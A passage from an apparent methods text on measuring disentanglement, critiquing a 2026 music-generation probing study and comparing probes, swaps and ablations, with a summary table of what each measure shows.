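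### Probing a block and swapping it

In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) probed three models that divide music into structure, such as pitch and tempo, and timbre, the characteristic sound of an instrument. Musicians can use such models to perform a swap, playing one recording's notes with another's instrument. To measure leakage, they compared a probe on the intended block with a probe on both blocks together.

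In the SS-VQ-VAE model, adding the timbre block to the structure block raised chord recognition accuracy by 31 points, so the timbre block held information about structure. Adding the structure block to the timbre block raised instrument recognition accuracy by only 0.2 points, and Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that little timbre information had leaked into the structure block. But the timbre block alone scored 98.2%, so the largest possible gain was 1.8 points. Combining blocks also improves accuracy only if the second block adds new information, so this comparison can't detect information that the second block merely duplicates. In code C, for example, the nuisance block holds t in full, yet adding it to the task block doesn't improve a probe for t.

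Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues note that control over the output also depends on the decoder. They cite earlier work for the view that separated representations are necessary but not sufficient for control. Code C is a counterexample to the claim that they are necessary, since all its swaps pass despite the leak.

A probe trains a new model to predict a factor from a block, so it can detect information that the original model's decoder doesn't use. A swap test keeps that decoder and shows how its output changes when the block is swapped. In Bach and colleagues' main model, the probe would have predicted the digit from the nuisance block just as well if the decoder had not used the digit information there.

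The table shows which of the four claims each measure bears on when the factors are independent.

| Measure | Present in the code | Confined to one part | Used by the decoder | Used in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the whole code | yes, if it succeeds | no | no | no |
| Probe on each block | yes, if it succeeds | yes, for information the probe can read | no | no |
| MIG, DCI and MCC | partly, best through informativeness | partly, for single units | no | no |
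| Block swap, decoded output | yes, if it succeeds | no | yes | no |
| Single-unit ablation, decoded output | not by itself | no | yes | no |
| Swap or ablation, model's own prediction | only for a successful swap | no | no | yes |

A successful swap shows that the exchanged block contains information about the factor, because the output takes on a value that differs between the two inputs and could only have come from that block. Ablation alone can't show this, as the toy unit g showed.
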